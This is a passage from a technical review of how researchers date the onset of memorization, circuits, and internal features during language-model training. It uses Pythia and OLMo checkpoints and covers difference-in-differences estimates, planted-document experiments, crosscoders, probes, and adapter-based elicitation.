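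The recall figures also show that a model can start reproducing a sequence long after training on it. The 12B model had trained on all of these sequences by the first checkpoint, yet half of those it eventually memorized did not pass the test there. Some of them probably occurred again later in the data, and others may have become easier to reproduce as the model improved in general. The precision figures show that, by the end of training, the model could no longer reproduce about 8% of the sequences it could reproduce at 16% of the run.

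Smaller models are no substitute for checkpoints of the model being studied. The fully trained 70M model memorized only 20% of what the 12B model did, although 96% of what it memorized was also memorized by the 12B model. The fully trained 6.9B model predicted the 12B model's memorization with a recall of 0.795, which is better than a 12B checkpoint at 58% of the run, for about the same amount of compute. Neither is close to reliable enough to rule out that the 12B model will memorize a given passage.

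### How a strict test delays the date

Requiring 32 correct tokens in a row is an exact-match score, so it can delay an onset date as described earlier. The delay is smaller for memorized text because the errors cluster. Biderman and colleagues found a spike in the number of passages scoring exactly 1. They had expected the number to fall smoothly as scores approached 1, as it would if the model had a constant chance of getting each token right. The spike suggests that a model that gets well into a memorized passage usually finishes it.

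Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 128 sequences through Pythia's checkpoints, concentrating on the 1B model. Half came from the published list of sequences the final model memorizes, and half were controls it does not memorize. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost double the figure for the controls. Far fewer sequences had passed the strict 32-token extraction test by then. A date from that test therefore marks the end of a gradual process, most of which happened before step 20,000.

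The test's results also varied between runs. When Eichin and colleagues reran the same models, between 10% and 20% of the sequences on the published list failed the test. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, which the team attributed to small numerical differences in hardware and software. One changed token is enough to turn a pass into a fail, so two laboratories could date the same sequence to different checkpoints.

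The loss on memorized sequences fell below the loss on the controls by step 256 for sequences with more than five copies in the data, and by step 1,000 for those with five copies or fewer. Eichin and colleagues infer from this that much of memorization happens at the very start of training. That is hard to accept for the rarer sequences, because step 1,000 is only 0.7% of the way through the run. If five copies of a sequence are scattered at random, the chance that the model has trained on any of them by then is less than 4%. Most of these sequences must have been easier to predict than the controls before the model had trained on them, perhaps because they resemble other text, so their low loss at step 1,000 is not evidence of memorization.

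### Memorization as a causal effect

To separate the two, a researcher needs to know how well the model would have predicted a passage if it had never trained on it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues built a method around this question in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They define memorization as a causal effect. Let Y(c, g) be the log-probability that the model at checkpoint c gives to passage x after training on it at step g, and let Y(c, ∞) be the log-probability it would have given without ever training on x. Then

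memorization of x at checkpoint c = Y(c, g) − Y(c, ∞).

Nobody can observe the second term, because the model did train on x. An extraction test effectively sets it to zero. This assumes that the model could not have produced the passage without training on it, which is reasonable for a long and unusual passage. But when the passage is short or formulaic, such as the opening of a standard software license, the test counts easily guessed text as memorized.

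Other researchers have estimated the missing term by training many models with and without a given passage. This takes a lot of compute, and the result is an average over models with the same design, not an estimate for one particular model. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating how the weights would change if a passage were removed. But they assume that training has converged, so they don't apply to checkpoints from the middle of a run.

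### Difference-in-differences

Lesci and colleagues borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Economists use it, for instance, to estimate the effect of a law by comparing the change in a state that passed it with the change over the same period in a state that did not. Here, the "state that passed the law" is a group of passages that the model trained on at step g, and the comparison is a set of held-out passages that it never trained on. Writing T for the average log-probability of the trained group and H for that of the held-out group, the estimate is

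effect(g, c) = [T(c) − T(g − 1)] − [H(c) − H(g − 1)].

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in nats per token, for a group of passages the model trained on between steps 40,000 and 41,000.

| | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 66,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained passages | −2.50 | −2.44 | −2.37 |
| Held-out passages | −2.40 | −2.39 | −2.30 |
| Trained minus held-out | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
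| Estimated effect | | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At step 41,000, the model predicts the trained passages less well than the held-out ones. The trained passages were harder to begin with, and the gap was 0.10 before the model trained on them and 0.05 afterward. The method attributes this 0.05 reduction to memorization, whereas comparing the groups only at step 41,000 would suggest that training had done harm. By step 66,000, both groups have improved a good deal, but the trained group's total improvement exceeds the held-out group's by only 0.03. The drop from 0.05 to 0.03 is forgetting, even though the model's predictions of the trained passages got better throughout.

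The estimate is valid under two assumptions. The parallel-trends assumption is that if the model had not trained on the trained group, it would have improved on that group by the same amount, on average, as on the held-out group. The groups may differ in difficulty, as they do in the table. But if the held-out set were mostly computer code and the trained group mostly novels, a stretch of training in which the model got much better at code would distort the estimate. The no-anticipation assumption is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. A duplicate earlier in the data would break this assumption, because the model would already have improved on the passage before its recorded exposure. For this reason, Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated corpus. They stopped the main analysis at step 95,000, before the second pass through the data.

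Under random sampling, a plain comparison of trained and held-out passages would also be correct on average, but much noisier. Passages vary greatly in difficulty, and comparing each group with its own earlier scores removes most of that variation. If passages' earlier and later scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference-in-differences estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the plain comparison, or a tenth when ρ is 0.95. At that correlation, with 100 trained and 2,000 held-out passages whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the standard error is about 0.016 for difference-in-differences and about 0.05 for the plain comparison, which is as large as the effect in the table.

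### Treating 1,000 batches as one moment

The formula needs a checkpoint from just before the exposure and one from just after it, but Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Lesci and colleagues therefore group the 1,000 batches between two checkpoints into what they call a macro-batch, and treat the model as if it had trained on all of them at the step of the later checkpoint. A passage known to be in the batch for step 40,300 is therefore assigned to step 41,000.

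A macro-batch contains about a million sequences. The team picked ten batches at random from each macro-batch and ten sequences from each batch, for a total of 100 sequences per macro-batch and about 14,300 over the whole run. They added 2,000 sequences from the corpus's validation set, which Pythia's developers confirmed they had not used for training. They scored every sequence at 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000. Economists call a table of repeated measurements of the same subjects a panel.

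Grouping passages has two drawbacks. The estimates cannot date the memorization of a particular passage, and the first measurement after exposure comes up to 999 steps late, or about 500 on average. If the effect fades quickly, the team's measure of "instantaneous" memorization misses some of it. To measure the true peak, a developer would have to save a checkpoint immediately after the batch in question.

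### Forgetting and the recency effect

All the Pythia sizes in the study showed an effect at the first checkpoint after exposure. The effect was larger early in training than late, and it rose and fell with the learning rate, which climbs briefly at the start of the run and then declines along a cosine curve.

Averaged over macro-batches, the effect then declined with distance from the exposure and leveled off after about 25,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens. Larger models kept more of it, and the team detected no lasting effect in the 70M model. For many macro-batches, no statistically significant effect was left at step 95,000, but with only 100 sequences in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected.

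At step 95,000, the model had memorized the most recent macro-batches best. Lesci and colleagues call this a recency effect and suggest that the learning rate explains it. Early in training, updates are large, so the model memorizes new text strongly but also overwrites what it memorized from earlier batches. Late in training, updates are smaller, so the model memorizes less from each batch but also forgets less of it.

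The pattern was similar across model sizes, and memorization in the 410M model predicted memorization in the 12B model well. Biderman and colleagues got poor recall from small models, but they were trying to predict which individual sequences a larger model would reproduce. That is much harder than predicting averages over groups of passages, which Lesci and colleagues compared.

### Does a passage's position in training matter?

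Two studies of models from the same suite reached conflicting conclusions. *Pythia* reports that a sequence's position in the training data has little influence on whether the model memorizes it, but Lesci and colleagues found that the model better remembers text from recent training steps. They suggest in a footnote that the results differ because the studies used different metrics and statistical methods.

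The metrics differ a great deal. A rise of 0.05 nats per token makes each token about 5% more probable, which will rarely change which token the model ranks first and would almost never make it reproduce an ordinary passage word for word. When Lesci and colleagues repeated their analysis using the share of tokens that the model ranked first, most of the instantaneous effect in the 410M model disappeared. It came back when they used the average rank of the correct token. A test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row is coarser than either of these measures.

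The statistical method may matter as much, because a good Poisson fit is weak evidence of a constant rate. If the average number of memorized sequences per group rose steadily from 4 at the start of the run to 6 at the end, the counts would have a mean of 5 and a variance of about 5.3, compared with 5 under a constant rate. The standard deviation would be only 3% higher, which would hardly show in a plot of the counts against a Poisson distribution, even though the last groups would contain on average 50% more memorized sequences than the first. Counting the memorized sequences in each tenth of the run would be a more direct test.

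Duplicates may also explain why the two results differ. A model is most likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in the training data, and when those copies are scattered over the run, no single position could matter. Lesci and colleagues reduced this problem by using the models trained on deduplicated data and looking at typical passages, most of which the model would never reproduce. If duplicated text makes up most of what a strict extraction test finds, both results could be correct for the text each team measured.

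Both papers advise developers to place sensitive text early in training. Pythia's developers recommend this because it gives early warning of memorization, and Lesci and colleagues because the model will have more time to forget the text. That forgetting also weakens the case for early warning, since the warning may concern text that the finished model no longer reproduces.

### Planted text

Researchers who plant passages in the training data can control each passage's neighbors and how often it occurs, which they cannot do with existing models. *Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of models whose developers inserted chosen passages at known points in training. They tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps up to step 48,000. In four runs, they restricted the insertions to part of the training and followed passages that they had inserted 256 times. Scores on planted Wikipedia passages and planted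 paraphrases rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended, and then declined.

The developers also compared models that received all their planted text early in training with models that received it late. The late group did better on the memorization tests, in line with the recency effect. Only the timing of the planted text changed, so differences between the passages cannot explain the result.

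Eichin and colleagues propose an explanation for why heavily duplicated text needs many copies to be memorized. At each Pythia checkpoint, they simulated one training step on a batch that included the sequence of interest and measured how the resulting weight changes affected the loss on that sequence. They approximated these changes because EleutherAI's public checkpoints lack the optimizer state. For sequences with more than five copies, updates from other training text worked against memorization from step 256 onward, and increasingly so as training continued. For memorized sequences with few copies, this effect was close to zero, which would explain how the model can retain them after a handful of exposures. The team studied only 32 sequences of each kind.

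### The OLMo 2 exposure study

The most tightly controlled experiment so far used OLMo 2 1B. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied whether anyone can tell from a model that it trained on a given document. They repeated the model's whole midtraining stage (50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates), starting from the checkpoint and optimizer state that Ai2 had released from just before the stage and using the same data in the same order. The only planned change was to replace about 0.2% of the text chunks with documents of their own. Ai2's original run, which had the same starting point and data but no planted documents, served as the counterfactual that Lesci and colleagues had to estimate.

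They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and difficulty. They planted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, in the training data. For each document, they computed a gain, the difference in average log-probability per token between their model and Ai2's. The effect of exposure is the planted document's gain minus its partner's, averaged over pairs. For the main result, they used 4,832 pairs in which the planted document was added once and a search of the earlier training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more.

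One exposure raised the log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The planted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs. The average effect is clear, but it is weak evidence about any one document. A threshold that flagged 1% of the documents the model had not trained on flagged only 3.8% of those it had. With 13 matched pairs, by contrast, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Dating is limited in the same way, because log-probabilities can show when a model trained on a body of similar documents, but seldom when it trained on one of them.

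Both runs saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which let the team follow the effect over time. Before a document's copy was inserted, the measured effect stayed within 0.0011 of zero. This directly tests the no-anticipation assumption, which Lesci and colleagues had to make without testing. The effect jumped at the first checkpoint after insertion, then decayed. On average, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

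None of this is visible in the finished model. At the end of midtraining, the effect was almost the same for documents planted early and late, and a researcher with only that checkpoint might conclude that the model forgets nothing. Two trends happen to cancel. The learning rate falls steadily to zero during the stage, so early copies left a much larger trace, but they also had more time to fade:

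| When the copy went in | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | About 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | About 0.018 |

Lesci and colleagues had proposed the same two factors to explain the recency effect in Pythia, where they did not cancel out. A different learning-rate schedule can shift the advantage to early or late text, which may be why findings on position have been so inconsistent. It also means that the size of an effect in a finished model can't be used to date the exposure.

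The decay figures understate the peaks and overstate the surviving shares, because the first reading came an average of 495 updates after a copy went in. The team planned the tracking after the experiment had begun and cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the surrounding data. The stage is slightly shorter than the 25,000 steps the effect took to level off in Pythia, where a step has the same number of tokens, so the study could not have shown whether the decay stops.

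Planting documents also improved the model's predictions of documents it had never trained on. Its predictions of the arXiv papers held out by coin flip improved by 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 that exposure added for arXiv papers. The planted text was mostly from arXiv, and training on it evidently made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. This matters for the parallel-trends assumption because, if the held-out passages come from different sources than the trained ones, a general improvement in one subject will look like memorization. An auditor comparing medical records with news articles would face this problem, but Lesci and colleagues were fairly safe from it because Pythia's data is shuffled and each macro-batch contains a similar mixture.

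The effect for planted arXiv papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. With eight copies, the 1% threshold detected 79% of documents, though this is based on only about 100 pairs. The team also put both models through Ai2's post-training recipe, with the same data and seeds. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the single-exposure effect to 70% of its earlier size, but it recovered to 89% after preference training and reinforcement learning. Post-training changed which documents showed the effect most strongly.

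### Facts that occur in many documents

A known data order can also help date knowledge that no single passage teaches. *Pythia* counts how often each number or name appeared in the training data before each checkpoint, then tests the checkpoints on arithmetic and trivia questions. It reports that models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about frequent terms after about step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly showed no such link.

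The developers call this a phase change, but the date may depend on how they scored answers. They marked each answer right or wrong, and a model that gets almost everything wrong cannot do much better on frequent terms than on rare ones. Step 65,000 may therefore be when the larger models first got enough answers right for a difference to show, and term frequency could have been shaping their predictions for some time before that.

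## 2024–2026: circuits and internal features followed through training

Task scores, like those behind Pythia's date of step 65,000, show when a model's answers changed but not what changed inside the network. Olsson and colleagues had studied one internal component, the induction head. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed complete circuits over all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. A circuit is the small part of a network that suffices to produce its behavior on one task. It consists of attention heads, MLP layers, and edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

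The team chose four simple tasks that even small models can learn and that other researchers had already studied in finished models.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected behavior | Score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | Difference in logits | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | Difference in logits | 70 |
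| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | An ending above 32 | Probability of valid endings minus invalid ones | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | Probability of agreeing verbs minus the others | 200 |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. All four measures are continuous, so the objection to all-or-nothing metrics mostly doesn't apply here.

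### Finding a circuit

Each prompt has a corrupted version with a different answer. In the first task, the corrupted version ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the answer becomes "John". To test a candidate circuit, the researchers run the model on the normal prompt but replace the signals on all edges outside the circuit with signals from the corrupted version. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce that preference. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test replaces the signals on nearly all of them.

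The most accurate way to choose the edges is to corrupt them individually and measure the damage. But the number of runs grows with the size of the model, which makes this too slow for 154 checkpoints of several models. Tigges and colleagues used a faster estimate called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u → v) ≈ (u′ − u) · g,

where u is the component's output on the normal prompt, u′ is its output on the twin, and g is the gradient, meaning how fast the loss changes as the input to v changes. If the signal on an edge moves from 1.0 to 3.0 and the loss rises by 0.2 per unit, the estimated damage is 0.4. A fixed number of passes through the model gives the scores for all edges at once, whatever the model's size. A gradient measures the slope at a single point, which can be misleading if the component's response happens to be flat there. The version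 that the team used averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

They then ranked the edges by absolute score and used a binary search to look for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The search started with a range of one edge to 5% of all edges and halved it after each test. Because the ranking can include edges that push the model away from the right answer, adding edges can lower a circuit's score, so the search may miss the true minimum.

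The 80% rule means little at checkpoints where the model cannot yet do the task. If the finished model prefers "Mary" by 3 logits, its circuit must preserve a preference of 2.4 logits. If an early checkpoint prefers "Mary" by only 0.05 logits, its circuit must preserve only 0.04, which a few arbitrary edges might do. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from such checkpoints are generally not meaningful. This method therefore cannot show a circuit forming well before the behavior appears.

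### When the heads appear

The team looked for four kinds of attention head in the circuits for the first and third tasks: induction heads; successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"); copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text; and name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it. They scored every head in a circuit for each behavior, added up the scores at each checkpoint and plotted the totals over training.

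In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the models began to perform the greater-than task immediately afterward. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on indirect object identification. Copy-suppression heads emerged over the same period, but at different speeds and strengths in different models.

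Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the new abilities. They checked separately that the heads matter in Pythia's circuits, which is stronger evidence than the timing. They scored only heads that were already in a circuit, so they would probably have missed a head that began copying names before the model could do the task. This choice partly explains why the dates of the heads and the abilities match so closely.

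Learning speed on the tasks did not increase steadily with model size. On indirect object identification, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the pace of the 160M model. Because all Pythia models train on the same data, the team sees this as support for a theory that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed in the training data. The team did not search for circuits in the two largest models because it would have taken too much compute.

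### Two checkpoints between 2 and 5 billion tokens

Pythia has only two checkpoints between 2 and 5 billion tokens, at step 1,000 (2.10 billion) and step 2,000 (4.19 billion). The checkpoints on either side are step 512 (1.07 billion) and step 3,000 (6.29 billion). If induction heads formed at 2.2 billion tokens in one model, 3 billion in another and 4.1 billion in a third, all three models would lack the heads at step 1,000 and have them at step 2,000, so their curves would rise together on a graph. The range for name-mover heads, 2 to 8 billion tokens, contains only three checkpoints.

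The shared date is still informative, because dates that differed by more than about a factor of two would have fallen in different onset intervals. The models with circuits range from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, a factor of 40, so size has at most a modest effect on when the heads form. The GPT-2 runs by Aoyama and colleagues support this for induction heads, but there is no independent check for the other three kinds of head. Researchers would have to repeat Pythia's early training to date these heads more precisely, because the public checkpoints lack the optimizer state.

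### Heads swap roles, but the algorithm stays the same

Attention heads did not keep their roles over Pythia's long training run, although they had seemed to in earlier studies of how heads form, which followed models for at most 50 million tokens. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost its successor behavior near the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 was acquiring it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady, so an auditor who monitored only one of these heads would report the loss of an ability that the model still had.

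To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, the team first worked out how the finished 160M model identifies the indirect object:

1. Induction heads find that one of the names has occurred twice. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads for this.
2. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

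They then measured how much each step mattered at other checkpoints. For the second step, they disrupted the S-inhibition heads, let the disruption reach the output only through the name-mover heads, and recorded the change in the model's preference for "Mary". They divided this by the change from disrupting everything that feeds the name-mover heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the third step. Once all the kinds of head were present, the shares stayed stable even while individual heads swapped roles.

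The team looked for the final algorithm at earlier checkpoints, so the test could miss a different method that the model used alongside it. A share just above 50% does not rule one out. But the result supports dating the algorithm as a whole and treating the dates of individual heads as provisional.

The components that made up each circuit also changed at different rates. The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 components with 15 in common have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. Overlap between checkpoints was higher and steadier in larger models, but the circuit for gendered pronouns changed substantially even late in training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

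### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Finding a circuit requires a task and a score, but crosscoders let researchers look for internal changes more broadly. They build on sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the model's internal space, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. If researchers fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, some of the features change and their order differs, so it is hard to match features between checkpoints.

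A crosscoder fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It takes the internal states that the checkpoints produce for the same token and encodes them as a single list of feature strengths, f. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's state from that list:

f = ReLU( Σ E_c · x_c + b ), summed over the checkpoints,

x̂_c = D_c · f + b_c,

where x_c is the internal state at checkpoint c, x̂_c is its reconstruction, and E_c and D_c are encoding and decoding matrices. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because every checkpoint shares f, feature 1,067 is the same feature throughout. Its direction in D_c can still change from one checkpoint to the next, and if that direction shrinks almost to zero, the feature is absent at checkpoint c.

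In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders with 16,384 features to study how three models learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They fitted each crosscoder to the model's middle layer, using 400 million tokens of the same type of data the model was trained on. They chose checkpoints by looking for shifts in accuracy or internal states.

| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens | What changed |
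|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion, but internal states kept changing |
| BLOOM 1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumped at 6 billion, by different amounts in different languages, and leveled off after 55 billion |

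BLOOM's checkpoints probably start too late to date induction heads. They start early enough for verb agreement, but the first two that Bayazit and colleagues chose are a factor of 11 apart. OLMo's internal states kept changing for almost 3 trillion tokens after its scores had settled, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't mean that the network has stopped developing.

To find the features that matter for agreement, the team estimated what would happen if they set each feature to zero. The effect of a feature is the resulting change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the wrong verb and the right one. They then worked out how a feature's total effect was divided among the checkpoints:

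share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect|, summed over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder.

In a crosscoder trained on Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 at the three checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features tied to particular tokens or languages gradually give way to more general ones.

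These shares date a feature only roughly. The preposition feature began to matter for agreement between 4 and 286 billion tokens, a range that covers 94% of Pythia's training. A share also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a feature that barely matters at any checkpoint can have a share of 0.99 at one of them. And because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that hurts agreement at one checkpoint and helps at another looks the same as one that helps at both.

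The shares can also fall and rise again. A feature for the word piece "man" had shares of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. The model would appear to have dropped the feature if a researcher compared only the first two checkpoints, and to have kept it throughout if they compared only the first and last.

### What happens when the early checkpoints are missing

He and colleagues ran a control that shows how much a crosscoder's results depend on the checkpoints it includes. They fitted their crosscoders to the weights of a model's output layer, which they call the readout, instead of to its internal states. The readout has one row for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies its final internal state (the hidden state) by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the results. For each of four models, they fitted one dictionary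 to all of these rows at 32 checkpoints.

The size of a feature's direction at each checkpoint shows how strong the feature was. In Pythia 1B, 24.1% of the features were early-decaying, meaning strong near the start of training and much weaker later. OLMo 2 7B had very few of these, but this may not reflect a difference between the model families, because the first OLMo checkpoint in the analysis came from step 150, while the Pythia checkpoints began with the untrained network.

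The team therefore fitted another Pythia 1B dictionary to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, or about 540 million tokens. The share of early-decaying features fell from 24.1% to 0.02%. When they instead kept the original dictionary and ignored everything before step 256 in its features' histories, the share was still 25.4%. So the share depends on whether the early checkpoints are included when the dictionary is fitted. Without them, the dictionary doesn't have to represent the near-random network.

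This removes the main reason to think that OLMo's readout develops differently, although some difference remains. In the late-start Pythia dictionary, 91% of the features were strongest at the first checkpoint and never fell below half their peak, whereas most OLMo features peaked late. The fitting settings also matter a great deal. For one dictionary size in Pythia 160M, the share of early-decaying features fell from about 46% to 7% as the team increased the penalty on using many features.

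The timing of the readout's main reorganization was much more stable. The team combined six measures of change, such as how far the features' directions rotated, and looked for the stretch of training in which they rose together. In 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, this was between steps 512 and about 1,600. Only two Pythia checkpoints fall within that stretch, so the date is only as precise as the one for the induction heads. For OLMo 2 7B, the best stretch was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

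A crosscoder can thus date a broad change in a model fairly reliably, but the histories of individual features depend on how the researchers set it up. Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders to both pairs and triplets of checkpoints to see whether their conclusions held.

### Information that the model does not yet use

A capability might exist inside a model before it appears in the answers. To test this, He and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the model's hidden state. For subject-verb agreement, the fact was whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored the probe on sentences it had not been trained on. The table gives accuracy as a fraction, so chance is 0.5 for both measures.

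| Model and sentence type | Probe, untrained network | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Answers, step 2,000 | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, simple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 6.9B, phrase between subject and verb | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 1B, simple | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 1B, phrase between subject and verb | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
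| Pythia 1B, relative clause about the subject | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

At step 512, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. By step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, the model's answers had improved for the first four rows. These checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether the model lagged the probe by a few steps or several hundred. For relative clauses, as in "The author that admires the senators", the gap was much longer and had not closed by the end of training. On another grammar test, which matches words like "herself" to the right person, the probe and the model's answers improved together.

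The probe is informative here because it did poorly on the untrained network. By contrast, probes on the untrained 6.9B model were 92% accurate for indirect object identification and 86% to 89% accurate for comparing two numbers. A network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about which tokens are in the prompt, and a probe can learn the answer from that information. Liu, Wang and colleagues had the same problem with powerful classifiers in 2021, but here it also affects simple ones. For these two tasks, the probes would put the onset at step 0, before the model had learned anything.

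A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Tigges and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer circuits, because circuits are tested by intervening on the model and measuring the effect. In Pythia 6.9B, the final probes for number comparison were at least 99% accurate, while the model's answers were 45% to 63% accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a value for each number, in which case they would not show that the model compares the numbers.

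The hidden state may also encode the skill before the readout can use it. The team tested this by passing the same hidden states through readouts from other checkpoints. None of the intermediate readouts helped the 6.9B model with agreement at step 512. The final readout raised Pythia 1B's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%. The example with "The keys to the cabinet" comes from this comparison. But when the team rotated the final readout to align as closely as possible with the step-1,000 readout, accuracy dropped to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on how the final readout's coordinates are oriented, and is weak evidence that the model already had the skill at step 1,000.

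Swapping readouts helped more with ordinary next-token prediction. Applying the step-1,000 readout to hidden states from step 256 reduced the loss by 1.50 nats. However, only 2.3% of the test tokens were English, and the best gain on those was 0.05 nats.

To test whether the readout's speed of learning affects such dates, the team trained four models of 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three of the runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the usual rate, the usual rate or four times it. The probe predicted how common the next token was, and the team compared it with the model's own predictions. The model caught up with the probe by step 1,024 in the two faster runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest, yet the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Two models that end up about equally good could therefore give different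 dates for an early behavior. The team did only one run per setting. The readout also made up 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

### Drawing out a behavior with extra training

Elicitation means drawing a behavior out of a model. The simplest method is a plain prompt, but a model may fail because it doesn't understand the format of the question. Researchers can also train the model briefly on examples and see whether it then succeeds. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared two such training methods across the training of OLMo 2 7B. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains a compact set of adjustments to its weight matrices, which can change the model's processing differently for each input. A shift adapter learns one list of numbers per layer and adds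 it to the hidden state, the same for every input. In a 1.5B model, LoRA had 9.2 million trainable numbers and the shift adapter about 40,000.

They tested 15 checkpoints on 17 tasks, including text classification, commonsense questions and science questions, with three seeds per task. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.30 on average. The last column of the table shows the number of runs in which neither method beat that baseline by more than 0.02.

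| Checkpoint | Plain prompt | Shift adapter | LoRA | Runs with no real gain, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 44 |
| 9 billion | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 42 |
| 105 billion | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 28 |
| 449 billion | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 3.9 trillion | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Released base model | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

If the threshold is an average accuracy of 0.60, the model crosses it between 105 and 449 billion tokens with either kind of extra training. With a plain prompt, it crosses the threshold only in the second stage of training, after more than 3.9 trillion tokens. The choice of elicitation method therefore moves the date by at least 3.4 trillion tokens, far more than any difference in checkpoint spacing discussed so far.

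Different tasks also appeared at different points in training. At 9 billion tokens, the shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86, above the released base model's 0.82 with a plain prompt. Science questions, specialist subjects and sentence completion came much later. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the shift adapter scored 0.71 at 449 billion tokens, while the plain prompt scored 0.28. The released base model reached only 0.44 with a plain prompt, and post-training raised the score to 0.52.

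### Does the extra training reveal a behavior or teach it?

These early dates are useful only if the extra training brings out something the model already has. Gröger and colleagues argue that a shift adapter mostly does this, because it adds the same numbers for every input, so only the frozen model can tell inputs apart. On 18 finished models, a shift adapter trained for one task raised accuracy on that task by 0.124 on average and lowered accuracy on the other 16 tasks by only 0.004.

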